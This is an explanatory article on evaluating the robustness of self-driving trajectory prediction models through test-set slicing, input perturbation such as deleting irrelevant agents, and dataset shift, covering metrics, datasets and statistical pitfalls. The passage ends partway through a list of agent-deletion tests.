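# Robustness evaluation of trajectory prediction models for self-driving by slicing, perturbation and dataset shift

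## What trajectory predictors do and three ways to test them

Trajectory prediction, also called motion forecasting, is the task of estimating where the road users around a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these estimates to make its own decisions, such as whether it can turn left before an oncoming car arrives. Researchers train prediction models on recorded traffic and usually report the average error on recordings kept out of training. A model with a low average error may still fail in rare scenes, with faulty inputs, or in a city absent from its training data. Other research therefore tests robustness, which here means that predictions stay accurate, or at least stable, when conditions are unusual.

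### The prediction task

Self-driving systems usually place prediction between perception and planning. Perception software detects cars, cyclists and pedestrians in camera images and lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and links the detections over time into tracks. The prediction model extends those tracks into the future, and the planner uses the predictions to choose the vehicle's own path. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts as the primary inputs to motion planning. Prediction and planning have since become less separate, at least at the robotaxi company Waymo. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single decoder that predicts what other road users will do and also generates trajectories for the vehicle itself. Most robustness studies rely on public benchmarks, which still treat prediction as a separate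 task.

An agent is any road user in a scene. The survey *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) denotes the state of agent $i$ at time $t$ by $x_i^t$, which contains the agent's position and often its velocity, acceleration and heading. With the present at $t = 0$, the model receives $X$, the states of all agents over the last $H$ time steps, and outputs $\hat{Y} = M_\theta(X)$, an estimate of their states $Y$ over the next $T$ steps, where $\theta$ denotes the parameters that training adjusts. Most models also take in a map, represented as chains of points that trace lane centres, road edges and crosswalks, and some take in traffic light states. Below, $X$ includes all of these inputs.

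The same past can lead to different futures, since a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on. Most models therefore output $K$ alternative trajectories for an agent (usually six), called modes, each with a probability. The ground truth is what the agent did next in the recording, so nobody has to label it by hand.

Nearly all current predictors share an encoder-decoder design. The encoder is a neural network that turns the histories, the map and the relations between agents into vectors, and the decoder turns an agent's vector into $K$ trajectories and $K$ probabilities. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) built a simple version and tested it with different combinations of inputs. They measured the average distance between the ground truth and the closest of six predicted trajectories over eight seconds.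 For vehicles, this error was 2.63 m when the model received only the agent's own past second. Adding the map reduced it to 1.54 m, adding the other agents instead reduced it to 1.67 m, and adding the map, the other agents and the traffic lights together reduced it to 1.34 m. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the map and the other agents, and a fault in either input could make predictions much worse.

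Five models recur in the robustness literature, particularly in three comparisons: *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) and *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026). Four are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to weigh each part of the input against the others. The table gives each model's size in millions of parameters, which varies from study to study.

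| Model | Design in outline | Roelofs and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Navarro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | recurrent network (LSTM), coordinates centred on the agent | 125 | – | – |
| SceneTransformer | transformer, one coordinate frame for the whole scene | 15 | – | 7.6 |
| Wayformer | transformer that merges all inputs early, coordinates centred on the agent | 42 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
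| MTR | transformer that starts from broad intentions and refines the movement locally | – | 60.1 | 27.2 |
| AutoBot | small transformer that models the agents' trajectories jointly | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Models with the same name can differ between studies. Feng and colleagues had to rebuild Wayformer because its developers had not released the code, and Navarro and colleagues shrank MTR to fit their computing budget. The designs date from 2021 and 2022, but the August 2026 study still tested four of them.

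### Scoring a prediction

The two standard error measures are distances in metres. Let $y_t$ be the ground-truth position of an agent at step $t$ and $\hat{y}_t^k$ its position in mode $k$. The minimum average displacement error and the minimum final displacement error are

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t^k - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert \hat{y}_T^k - y_T \rVert .$$

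A study then averages these values over all the agents it scores.

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s, so its ground truth at 1, 2 and 3 seconds is (10,0), (20,0) and (30,0). A model outputs two modes. Mode A is (10,0), (20,1) and (30,2), where the speed is right but the car drifts sideways. Its distances from the ground truth are 0, 1 and 2 m, which average 1 m. Mode B is (9,0), (17,0) and (24,0), where the car stays in line but slows down. Its distances are 1, 3 and 6 m, which average 3.33 m. Mode A has both the smaller average distance and the smaller final distance, so minADE is 1 m and minFDE is 2 m.

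Mode B does not affect that result, even if it runs through a building. The modes' probabilities do not affect it either, so minADE is 1 m even if the model gives mode B a probability of 90%. The variant brier-minFDE corrects this slightly by adding $(1-p)^2$ to minFDE, where $p$ is the probability of the best mode. In the example, the 2 m minFDE becomes 2.81 if mode A has a probability of 10% and 2.01 if it has 90%. The penalty never exceeds 1, so it is small compared with the large errors that matter most.

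Scoring only the best of a model's modes can make its error look much smaller. In the December 2022 leaderboard that Wilson and colleagues reproduce, BANet, the winner of that year's Argoverse 2 challenge, had a minFDE of 1.36 m with six modes and 4.61 m with one. The second figure is closer to what a planner faces on the road, since it cannot wait to find out which mode was right. Ettinger and colleagues likewise found that minADE keeps improving as a model outputs more trajectories. Mean average precision, which also takes the probabilities into account, stopped improving at three trajectories for forecasts of 3 and 5 seconds and at six for 8 seconds.

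Scoring is also difficult because the recording shows only one of several futures that could have happened. If a driver went straight where turning was just as likely, a model that predicted only "straight" scores as well as one that predicted both, and a model that predicted only a sensible turn scores very badly. Roelofs and colleagues also note that the ground truth may be only one of several correct ways to drive. The effects of chance partly average out over enough scenes, but they may not in a small set of rare scenes.

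Miss rate is the share of cases in which no mode ends close enough to the ground truth, but papers define "close enough" differently. Feng and colleagues count a miss when minFDE exceeds 2 m, so the example above, at exactly 2 m, does not count as a miss. Ettinger and colleagues would count it, because they set separate limits for errors along and across the direction of travel. At 3 seconds a mode may be at most 1 m off to the side, and mode A is 2 m off. The limits are tighter for slow agents and looser for longer forecasts, reaching 3 m sideways and 6 m lengthwise at 8 seconds. These definitions date from 2021. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* notes that the company's public leaderboard has included revised metrics since 2024.

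Definitions of collision rate differ even more. Navarro and colleagues count the share of scenarios in which a predicted trajectory comes within 0.25 m of another agent's recorded trajectory. The nearest equivalent in Ettinger and colleagues' paper is the overlap rate, which uses only the most probable prediction and counts any overlap between the boxes that enclose the agents. If trajectories trace the agents' centres, a 0.25 m limit would miss a crash between two cars whose centres pass a metre apart. The published figures also differ widely. On ordinary Waymo data, Wayformer had an overlap rate of about 19% in Roelofs and colleagues' study and a collision rate of 6% in Navarro and colleagues', although the two versions of the model also differed.

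Collision measures of this kind share a weakness with the distance errors, because the other agents follow their recorded paths regardless of the prediction. If a driver gave way in the recording but a predicted mode has that driver go first, the measure counts a collision, though the other car might well have braked.

### Three datasets and the ordinary test

Three public datasets supply most of the evidence. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), introduced by Ettinger and colleagues, has about 570 hours of driving from six US cities. Models receive 1 second of history and predict the next 8 seconds. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios, also from six US cities, with 5 seconds of history and a 6-second prediction horizon. Each scenario has one focal agent, whose future the model is scored on. The smallest dataset, nuScenes, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore (Caesar,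 Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). According to Feng and colleagues, prediction studies use it with 2 seconds of history and a 6-second horizon.

None of the three datasets is a random sample of driving. Waymo's researchers searched a far larger archive for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and other interactions. Wilson and colleagues ranked tracks by how interesting they were, and Caesar and colleagues picked their scenes by hand. The average error on such data therefore doesn't estimate the error per mile on the road. It may well be too high, since most driving is less eventful. However, WOMD is too easy in one respect, because its tracks come from software that runs after the drive and can use later frames to correct earlier ones. This makes them cleaner than what a car has to work with in real time.

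The standard test keeps part of the dataset out of training and scores the model on it. Argoverse 2 is split at random, with 80% of the scenarios for training and 10% each for validation (checks during development) and testing. WOMD instead assigns recordings by a code computed from the date and the vehicle, so that everything one car recorded on one day falls into the same part. This prevents street scenes recorded a few seconds apart by the same car from being split between training and testing. But the test scenes still come from the same cities and fleet as the training scenes, and were chosen by the same selection rules. The training and test data therefore have, in effect, the same distribution, which makes this an in-distribution test.

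Navarro and colleagues show that such a test reveals little about how models perform when conditions change. They randomly divided about 45,000 WOMD scenarios, trained five models (four of those in the table and a simple baseline) and compared the errors on the validation and test parts. Averaged over the models, minADE differed by 0.39%, minFDE by 0.57% and miss rate by 1.25%. These small differences show that one random part of a dataset is about as hard as another. They don't prove that the models avoided overfitting, because neither part was used for training. To test models under different conditions, researchers have to create the difference on purpose.

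### Slicing, perturbation and dataset shift

Roelofs and colleagues sort the ways of doing so into three families: slicing, perturbation and dataset shift. They define them in words, but the differences are easier to keep apart in symbols. Let $P$ be the distribution from which the training data and the ordinary test data come, $M$ the trained model, and $\ell$ an error measure such as minADE. The ordinary test estimates the expected error

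$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(M(X), Y)\big].$$

Slicing estimates the same quantity for scenes that share an attribute $A$, such as a high speed or a left turn:

$$R_a = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(M(X), Y) \mid A = a\big].$$

Slicing changes only which scenes are evaluated together, while the model, inputs and ground truth stay the same. The overall error is the average of the slice errors, weighted by how common each slice is, so it can hide large errors in rare scenes. Suppose a model has an error of 0.9 m in 98% of scenes and 5 m in the remaining 2%. The average is 0.98 m. If the error in the rare scenes doubles to 10 m, the average rises only to 1.08 m. Slicing reveals the 10 m error and takes little extra computation because the predictions already exist. However, scenes in a slice usually have more in common than the attribute that defines it. Fast scenes, for instance,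 tend to be on wide roads, so a high error at high speed may not be due to speed.

Perturbation keeps the scenes and changes what the model receives. With $\tau$ for the change, for example deleting an agent or adding noise to its position, the expected error is

$$R_\tau = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(M(\tau(X)), Y)\big].$$

Here the researcher runs the model on each scene with and without the change $\tau$, so any difference in the output must come from $\tau$. Because the formula still uses the original ground truth $Y$, the comparison makes sense only if $Y$ is still correct after the change. This always holds when $\tau$ imitates a sensor fault, since only the measurement gets worse and the traffic situation stays the same. It may not hold when $\tau$ deletes a road user. If the car braked for a pedestrian and that pedestrian is removed, a good model should no longer predict the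 recorded braking. Roelofs and colleagues state the condition as $f(X + \Delta X) = f(X) = Y$, where $f$ is the true relation between a scene and the trajectory and $\Delta X$ is the change. In their experiment, they had people judge which agents a driver could ignore.

Dataset shift replaces the distribution itself:

$$R_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(M(X), Y)\big], \qquad Q \neq P.$$

In a dataset-shift test, the model and the error measure stay fixed and everything else may vary, including things nobody meant to test, such as how a second dataset was labelled. For one such test, Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, the organisers remove all scenes with rain or snow from the ordinary data and take the shifted evaluation data from two other cities, Innopolis and Ann Arbor, with precipitation included. This is closer to what a car encounters when a company starts operating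 somewhere new. But the place and the weather change together, so a higher total error doesn't show which of them caused it. Dataset-shift tests are also the most expensive kind if they require new recordings. Roelofs and colleagues found fewer of these tests and gave the expense as the reason.

Researchers had already used perturbation to test image and language models. They added noise to pixels, rotated pictures and altered words in sentences to see whether the output changed. Roelofs and colleagues consider traffic closer to language than to images, because a scene consists of separate agents and road elements, much as a sentence consists of words, and it is easier to remove one without changing the correct answer.

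Hagenus and colleagues divide the field differently. They recognise only two evaluation strategies, testing on sliced data and testing on perturbed data, and they put tests by geographical location under slicing. They treat shift as the underlying problem, because training and test data are rarely independent samples of one distribution in practice, and a model that does badly on a slice may have trouble with out-of-distribution data generally. They also use "robustness" to mean consistent output under small natural variations in the input, consistent output under the worst small change an attacker could find, and resistance to overfitting. A model could easily have one of these properties and lack another.

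They can reasonably place location under slicing, because the same test scenes can form a slice or a dataset shift depending on the training data. For example, if a model trained on nuScenes is scored only on Singapore scenes, the test is a slice if the training data included other scenes from Singapore. If the model was trained only on Boston scenes, the same test is a dataset shift. In the second case, $Q$ is $P$ restricted to $A = a$, and the training set of $M$ has changed. Researchers use this when they re-split a dataset by removing one kind of scene from training and keeping it for the test. This creates a shift without new recordings and keeps the labels and map format constant.

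The line between perturbation and shift is also blurry. Deleting most of the agents from every scene produces a dataset of unusually empty roads, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest that models may fail on their altered scenes partly because such scenes are rare in training. Readers therefore can't rely much on a test's label and have to check which scenes the model trained on and whether the ground truth still fits the input.

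According to the survey, developers can make a predictor more robust by rebalancing the training set towards neglected slices, adding perturbed scenes to it, changing the architecture, or modifying the model after training, for instance by pruning parameters. Hagenus and colleagues found no study that had tried modifying a trajectory predictor after training to make it more robust. They also warn that training on perturbed data often makes a model worse on clean data, so a gain on a perturbation test needs to be considered alongside the model's error on clean data.

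## Slicing: scoring a model on parts of its test set

To slice a test set, a researcher sorts the scored trajectories into buckets by an attribute, such as the manoeuvre an agent makes, and averages the error in each bucket. The researcher can then compare the buckets with each other, or compare two models bucket by bucket.

Rare scenes barely affect the average error, so a new version of a model can get worse at them and still score better overall. Suppose straight driving makes up 95% of a test set and has a mean error of 0.5 m, while turns make up 5% and have a mean error of 2.0 m. The overall mean is 0.575 m. If the new version's error is 20% higher on turns, the overall mean rises only to 0.595 m. If its error is also 5% lower on straight driving, the overall mean falls to 0.571 m.

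A model that ranks first on one slice can rank last on another. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) compared three models on WOMD: a constant-velocity rule, a recurrent network (LSTM) that receives only the agent's own past, and MotionCNN, which also receives the map and the other agents. Waymo had selected about 7% of the trajectories for a prediction challenge, favouring interesting behaviour. For vehicles in that selection, minADE was 3.89 m for constant velocity, 2.03 m for the LSTM and 1.48 m for MotionCNN. For the other vehicles, it was 0.64 m, 0.39 m and 0.81 m, so MotionCNN came last. Training data probably explains much of this. MotionCNN was trained only on the challenge trajectories, where about 0.1% of agents stand still throughout, against 53% in the whole dataset. The results therefore show a weakness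 in MotionCNN as trained, but not which design is better.

### Attributes in use

Speed and agent type are among the simplest attributes to slice by. Roelofs and colleagues break down the results of their perturbation tests by speed. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on WOMD, its minADE was 0.78 m for vehicles, 0.72 m for cyclists and 0.35 m for pedestrians, with miss rates of 16%, 19% and 7%. Cyclists look slightly easier to predict than vehicles by minADE but harder by miss rate. The error for pedestrians is probably low mostly because they move slowly. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 11 m in 8 seconds, while a car at 10 m/s covers 80 m. Errors in metres are therefore a poor way to compare slices whose agents move at such different speeds, but they still work for comparing two models within one slice.

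Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues also sliced by history length. The LSTM's minADE was 0.57 m for vehicles that had been visible for the full second of history and 1.36 m for those that had appeared at most 0.3 seconds before the prediction. Hagenus and colleagues recommend slicing by region because most driving data comes from the USA, Western Europe and East Asia.

A "crowded" slice, defined by the number of agents, can contain rather different scenes in different datasets. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that converts driving datasets to one format and computes the same features for all of them, including speed, acceleration, time to collision, trajectory type and Kalman difficulty. In samples of 5,000 scenarios from each of three datasets, a typical WOMD scenario had 49 vehicles and 3 pedestrians, while one from nuPlan, a dataset for testing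 planners, had 33 vehicles and 21 pedestrians. The toolkit can also divide each feature into bands at chosen percentiles, such as the 25th, 75th and 90th. The top band is then the most extreme tenth of that dataset, which may be mild compared with another dataset.

*SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictor designed for rare cases and reports its scores by manoeuvre. On nuScenes, its minFDE at 6 seconds was 1.41 m for abrupt lane changes, 1.28 m for sharp turns and 0.78 m for normal driving. A good score on a manoeuvre slice doesn't always mean that a model can predict the manoeuvre. In the 2022 comparison, the constant-velocity model had the lowest minADE for vehicles that were standing still and then started to move (0.821 m, against 0.828 m for the LSTM). It predicted that they would stay where they were, which was nearly right for those that set off late.

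Measures of safety-criticality usually combine several features, such as the deceleration a vehicle needs to avoid a crash, $\Delta v^2/2d$, where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed and $d$ the gap. A car that closes at 10 m/s on another 20 m ahead would have to brake at 2.5 m/s². Navarro and colleagues' toolkit caps the feature values at set thresholds and uses their weighted sum to score each agent and scene, following the safety score of an earlier project, SafeShift. WOMD had the most high-scoring scenes of the three datasets. Navarro and colleagues did not run any predictor on these scenes, so the scores show where the data is most dangerous but not whether models fail there.

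### Kalman difficulty and trajectory shape

Kalman difficulty is the error a very simple predictor makes on a trajectory. A Kalman filter estimates an agent's position and velocity from noisy observations. At each step it predicts where the agent should be if it kept its velocity, then corrects both estimates towards the observed position. After the last observation there is nothing left to correct, so a constant-velocity filter continues in a straight line. With $\hat p_0$ and $\hat v_0$ for its final estimates of position and velocity, $h$ for the forecast length in seconds and $y_T$ for the true end point, the difficulty is

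$$D = \lVert \hat p_0 + h\,\hat v_0 - y_T \rVert .$$

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s drives 30 m ahead, turns left and drives another 30 m during a 6-second forecast. The Kalman filter predicts that it will be 60 m ahead, which is 42 m from where it ends up, so the difficulty is 42 m. The same manoeuvre at 3 m/s has a difficulty of only 13 m. A car that brakes gently from 25 m/s, at 2 m/s², has a difficulty of 36 m, though it never turns. Kalman difficulty therefore mixes speed with departure from a straight path, and it can rank ordinary braking as harder than a slow but complicated turn.

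Feng and colleagues measured trajectory difficulty for vehicles in the three main datasets. About 24% of WOMD trajectories had a difficulty below 10 m, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. They then scored two versions of MTR on nuScenes, one trained only on nuScenes and the other on all three datasets. The nuScenes-only version had a brier-minFDE of 2.73 for easy trajectories (below 30 m), 4.52 for medium ones (30 to 50 m) and 4.25 for hard ones (50 to 100 m). Training on all three datasets reduced these errors to 2.23, 2.97 and 4.20. The larger training set helped most in the medium bin, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its many additional medium trajectories, and hardly at all in the hard bin. The overall error, which fell from 2.86 to 2.27, doesn't show these differences between bins.

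They also sorted trajectories into the eight shapes that Waymo defined for WOMD. "Straight left" and "straight right" roughly mean paths that end off to one side without a turn. Straight trajectories make up 54% to 68% of each dataset, and U-turns are very rare. The table gives brier-minFDE, where lower is better.

| Shape | MTR trained on nuScenes, tested on nuScenes | MTR trained on all three, tested on nuScenes | AutoBot, trained and tested on WOMD | MTR, trained and tested on WOMD |
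|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 | 2.21 | 2.13 |
| Straight left | 4.26 | 3.06 | 2.69 | 2.90 |
| Straight right | 4.85 | 3.13 | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 | 2.69 | 2.64 |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 | 2.99 | 2.83 |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 | 4.32 | 4.58 |
| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 | 8.06 | 5.96 |
| All | 2.86 | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.12 |

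On nuScenes, the extra data helped most with U-turns and left turns. Feng and colleagues write that it helped with every shape, but in their own figures, performance on stationary vehicles got slightly worse. On WOMD, MTR is better overall, but AutoBot, a far smaller model, is better on three of the eight shapes. Feng and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, and the U-turn results in particular may depend on a handful of trajectories.

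### The long tail

Researchers call the many rare and difficult cases at the end of a distribution its long tail. In *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (2021), Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues were the first to study it systematically in trajectory prediction. They ranked test samples by Kalman error and reported the hardest 1%, 2% and 3% separately. On nuScenes, a modified version of Trajectron++, a leading model at the time, had a minFDE of 0.32 m overall and 1.02 m on the hardest 1%. They then added a training objective that pulls difficult samples closer together in the network's internal representation, so that the network can learn what they have in common. This reduced the error on the hardest 1% to 0.85 m and the average to 0.30 m. A cruder remedy, giving rare samples more weight in training, reduced the error on the hardest 1% of the pedestrian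 dataset ETH-UCY from 0.87 m to 0.76 m but raised the average from 0.32 m to 0.56 m.

In their results on ETH-UCY, the original Trajectron++ unexpectedly had a lower minFDE on the hardest 1% (1.23 m) than on the hardest 2% (1.51 m). *FEND* (2023) reported the same pattern and concluded that Kalman error doesn't show what is hard for a neural network. This seems right, since a network can learn regular departures from a straight line, such as a bend that everyone follows. *TrACT* (2024) instead grouped samples by how the network's error on them changes during training. *CDKFormer* (2025) also objected that difficulty scores and groupings based on the focal agent's motion often overlook the other agents and the surroundings.

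Rao and colleagues responded by defining the tail in three ways. They use the minFDE of a trained Trajectron++, the complexity of the agent's own motion (its largest jerk, or change in acceleration, and its largest turning rate), and its collision risk. With $c$ and $v$ for the agent's position and velocity and $c_j$ and $v_j$ for those of another agent, the risk is

$$\max_{t,j}\ \frac{\big[-(c_j-c)\cdot(v_j-v)\big]_+}{\lVert c_j-c\rVert^2},$$

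where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. This is the closing speed divided by the distance, or one over the time to collision.

SAIL predicted the riskiest 1% of scenes better than the riskiest 2%, with a minFDE at 6 seconds of 1.50 m against 1.70 m. Outside the riskiest 5%, it was 0.79 m. Rao and colleagues suggest that the top 1% includes predictable hazards such as steady driving close behind another car. But the risk formula gives zero when one car follows another at the same speed, however small the gap. Oncoming traffic may be a better explanation, because the formula doesn't account for whether the cars' paths cross. Two cars that pass in opposite lanes at 10 m/s each, 3.5 m apart, reach 2.9 per second, equivalent to being a third of a second from a crash. A car that approaches a stationary one at 10 m/s from 10 m away scores only 1.0.

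Rare scenes and hard scenes overlap less than the term "long tail" suggests. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026) measured the overlap for a model that steers through cities, a task related to forecasting. Only 24% of the hard episodes were rare, so a test set of only rare episodes would have missed about three quarters of the hard ones. Rare episodes were still roughly three times as likely to be hard as episodes overall (14% versus about 5%).

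### Attributes computed from the future

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a slice by a function $g(X, Y)$ that equals 1 for samples inside the slice and 0 outside it. It matters whether $g$ uses $Y$, the future. Current speed, agent type, number of agents, location and history length depend only on the input $X$. Trajectory shape and Kalman difficulty depend on where the agent went afterwards. So do all three of Rao and colleagues' definitions, because they use either a prediction error or the entire trajectory.

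A slice that depends on the future selects hard cases by construction. Suppose 100 cars approach a junction with identical histories, and 90 go straight while 10 turn. The probability penalty in brier-minFDE, averaged over all 100 cars, is lowest when the model gives "straight" a probability of 90% and "turn" 10%. Yet this model looks badly calibrated on turns, because its penalty is $(1-0.1)^2 = 0.81$ on the slice of turning cars and only 0.01 on the slice of cars that went straight. With only one mode the effect is far worse, because the model has to choose "straight" and is many metres off for every car that turns. Some of the extra error on turns in the table above must arise because identical histories can lead to different futures, and no improvement in the model could remove it.

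A slice is most biased against a model when that model's own errors define it. Makansi and colleagues report that Trajectron++ had a minFDE of 0.39 m on nuScenes overall and 1.21 m on the hardest 1% of scenes by Kalman error. Rao and colleagues list a version with the same overall error at 4.43 m on the hardest 1% by Trajectron++'s own error. Part of any error is due to chance, and a slice of one model's worst scenes collects those where chance made its error larger. A different model of equal quality would score better on them. This makes comparisons with Trajectron++ on that slice unfair, though SAIL's lead over the next-best model there (1.58 m against 2.22 m) is less affected because neither model's errors were used to select the scenes. To reduce the bias, Rao and colleagues also scored each model on its own worst cases. PGP, a model from 2021, had a minFDE of 21.92 m on its worst 1%.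 This score is useful for showing how large a model's worst errors get, but the scenes may have nothing in common except the high error.

Slices defined by what happens after the prediction can still be used to compare models, as long as none of those models was used to choose the scenes. They are less useful on the road, because the car can't know that the vehicle ahead belongs to the "left turn" slice until it has turned. A developer who wants to know when to distrust the predictor needs slices defined by the input, such as whether the vehicle's lane allows a turn. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, train a network to estimate from the observed motion how critical a scene is, partly because earlier scenario-based evaluations relied on predefined categories.

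### Finding weak slices automatically

A researcher who chooses the attributes can only find the weaknesses those attributes describe. Methods for discovering slices automatically come mostly from image recognition. According to *HiBug2* (2025), early methods gather a model's failures and group those that lie close together in an internal representation. People or a captioning model then describe what each group has in common. Other methods start from named attributes and search through combinations of them. The resulting slices are easy to interpret but very numerous. Ten attributes with four buckets each yield 40 simple slices, 720 combinations of two and 7,680 combinations of three. *GH-ESD* (2025) narrows the search by having a language model propose likely failure patterns, and combines these with descriptions of image regions.

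The study of urban navigation applied the clustering approach to movement by grouping its hard samples. It found that planning errors dominated in scenes where the vehicle had to stop in dense pedestrian traffic, while encounters with scooters and cyclists mainly produced prediction errors and collision risks. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that the number of slices strongly affects their quality and that researchers often choose it by rule of thumb.

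Slice discovery also needs data that the model did not train on, because a network may fit its training data almost perfectly and make few informative mistakes there. Each discovered slice then needs checking on another set of scenes, because the search picks groups with high errors, and some groups will have high errors by chance.

### Small slices and many comparisons

Finer slices contain fewer scenes, so their mean errors are less certain. If the errors in a slice of $n$ independent scenes have standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval for their mean is roughly $\pm 1.96\, s/\sqrt{n}$. For 50 scenes and a standard deviation of 2 m, that is ±0.55 m. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 m would take more than 1,500 scenes.

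Real errors can vary much more. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues are unusual in reporting the spread. For MotionCNN's vehicle forecasts at 7.6 seconds, the minFDE had a mean of 10.1 m, a standard deviation of 11.0 m and a maximum of 150 m. With 50 such trajectories, the interval would be about ±3.1 m. An interval calculated this way is too narrow if several trajectories come from the same scene, because their errors tend to be similar. Suppose the 50 trajectories with a standard deviation of 2 m come from 10 scenes, five from each, and errors within a scene have a correlation of 0.5. They then carry about as much information as 17 independent trajectories, and the interval widens from ±0.55 m to ±0.96 m. Bootstrapping by resampling whole scenes accounts for this correlation, but it is also unreliable with very few scenes.

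Comparing two models on the same slice is easier than estimating either model's error, because a scene that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The researcher can subtract the two errors in each scene and calculate a confidence interval for the mean difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, 50 independent scenes give a 95% interval of about ±0.14 m.

Testing many slices also makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 5% level, a test has a 1 in 20 chance of flagging a slice that has no real weakness. With 20 independent tests of such slices, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest correction (Bonferroni's) divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a 0.25% level. It remains valid when slices overlap, as they do if a fast left turn counts as both "fast" and "left turn". But it widens the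 interval in the 50-scene example from ±0.55 m to about ±0.85 m, which makes real weaknesses easier to miss. An alternative is to treat the first round as a search and retest only the most suspicious slices on new scenes.

### Causes and missing scenes

Even a large and reliable difference between slices is only an association. For pedestrians, the LSTM's minADE was 2.1 times as high with a late detection as with a full history. Missing history may not be the reason, because the error of the constant-velocity rule, which uses only the last observed state, rose by a factor of 2.2. Pedestrians who appear late may simply be harder to predict, or their measured speed may be less accurate. For vehicles, the error with a late detection was 1.3 times as high for constant velocity and 2.4 times as high for the LSTM, so missing history probably does matter there. Scoring a simple baseline on the same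 slices is an easy way to check for other explanations, but to isolate the cause a researcher would have to shorten the history of the same trajectories, which is a perturbation.

Slicing also can't test situations that are missing from the recorded data. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues had to leave some of their results blank because their evaluation data contained no agent that disappeared and then reappeared, and no pedestrian or cyclist that stood still during the observation. Makansi and colleagues point out that the datasets contain no fatal collisions. Navarro and colleagues' toolkit can, however, look for scenes that came close to danger. It replaces one agent's recorded future with constant-velocity motion, as if that agent had failed to react, and checks whether the danger score rises. This check flagged more than half of the scenarios in each of the three datasets, so the size of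 the rise is probably more informative than the flag.

Some events are too rare in the data to measure how often a model fails on them. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle that unexpectedly reversed on a two-way road while the model predicted that it would drive forward. One such recording shows only that the failure can happen. Researchers can also re-split the dataset to test a model on kinds of scene that were absent from its training. For example, *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) tests models on combinations of what the vehicle is doing and what the traffic around it is doing that were held out of training.

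## Deleting agents that should not matter

Most road users in a recorded scene have no effect on what a particular car does. If a van parked two streets away had been missing, the car would have driven the same way, so a predictor should give the same forecast with or without the van. Roelofs and colleagues tested this by deleting such agents from WOMD scenes and measuring how much the predictions of three models changed. The study dates from 2022 and appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024. Several later studies, including Navarro and colleagues' 2026 benchmark BackgroundAgents, reuse its labels.

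### Labelling the agents

The test should delete only agents whose removal doesn't change the ground truth, which is the condition $f(X+\Delta X) = f(X) = Y$ from earlier. Such deletions are non-causal perturbations. A model $\hat f$ is robust to them if its prediction stays the same, $\hat f(X+\Delta X) = \hat f(X)$, even if that prediction is wrong.

Roelofs and colleagues asked people to judge which agents matter, because a recording can't show what a driver would have done if an agent had been absent. Annotators watched 20-second recordings from the WOMD validation set and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in the self-driving car's place. They also marked agents if the driver would react to something those agents were likely to do. The focal agent is always the self-driving car, because its cameras and lidar supply the only view of the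 scene. The test therefore measures how well models forecast the recording vehicle, whereas on the road they mostly have to forecast other road users.

Deleting a causal agent by mistake would invalidate the comparison, while keeping an irrelevant one does little harm, so the labelling rules leaned towards including too many agents. Five annotators labelled each scene, marking an agent when in doubt, and an agent counted as causal if any of them had marked it. The labels are even more cautious because WOMD cuts each 20-second recording into overlapping examples of about 9 seconds, and an agent that mattered at any point in the recording counts as causal in all of them.

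On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were causal. Causal agents were 28 m from the car on average, compared with 49 m for all agents. Cyclists were the most likely to be causal and pedestrians the least, perhaps because cyclists share the road while many pedestrians stay on the pavement.

All five annotators agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24% were marked by only one annotator. On average, each annotator therefore added about 5% of the list that no one else marked, and a sixth annotator would probably have added a few more. Requiring two annotators to agree would have reduced the share of agents labeled causal from 13% to about 10%.

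The instructions left out some influences, so more annotators would not have helped with those. For example, if the self-driving car is behind a queue of five cars and the first one brakes, the cars behind it may have to brake in turn, but annotators only had to mark the car directly in front of the self-driving car.

### Four deletions and a measure of change

To delete an agent, Roelofs and colleagues marked all its measurements as invalid and checked that each model then ignored it. They tried four deletions:

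- all non-causal agents;
- a random selection of non-causal agents, equal in number to the scene's causal agents;
- all agents that moved less than 0.1 m, such as parked cars, a few of which are causal;
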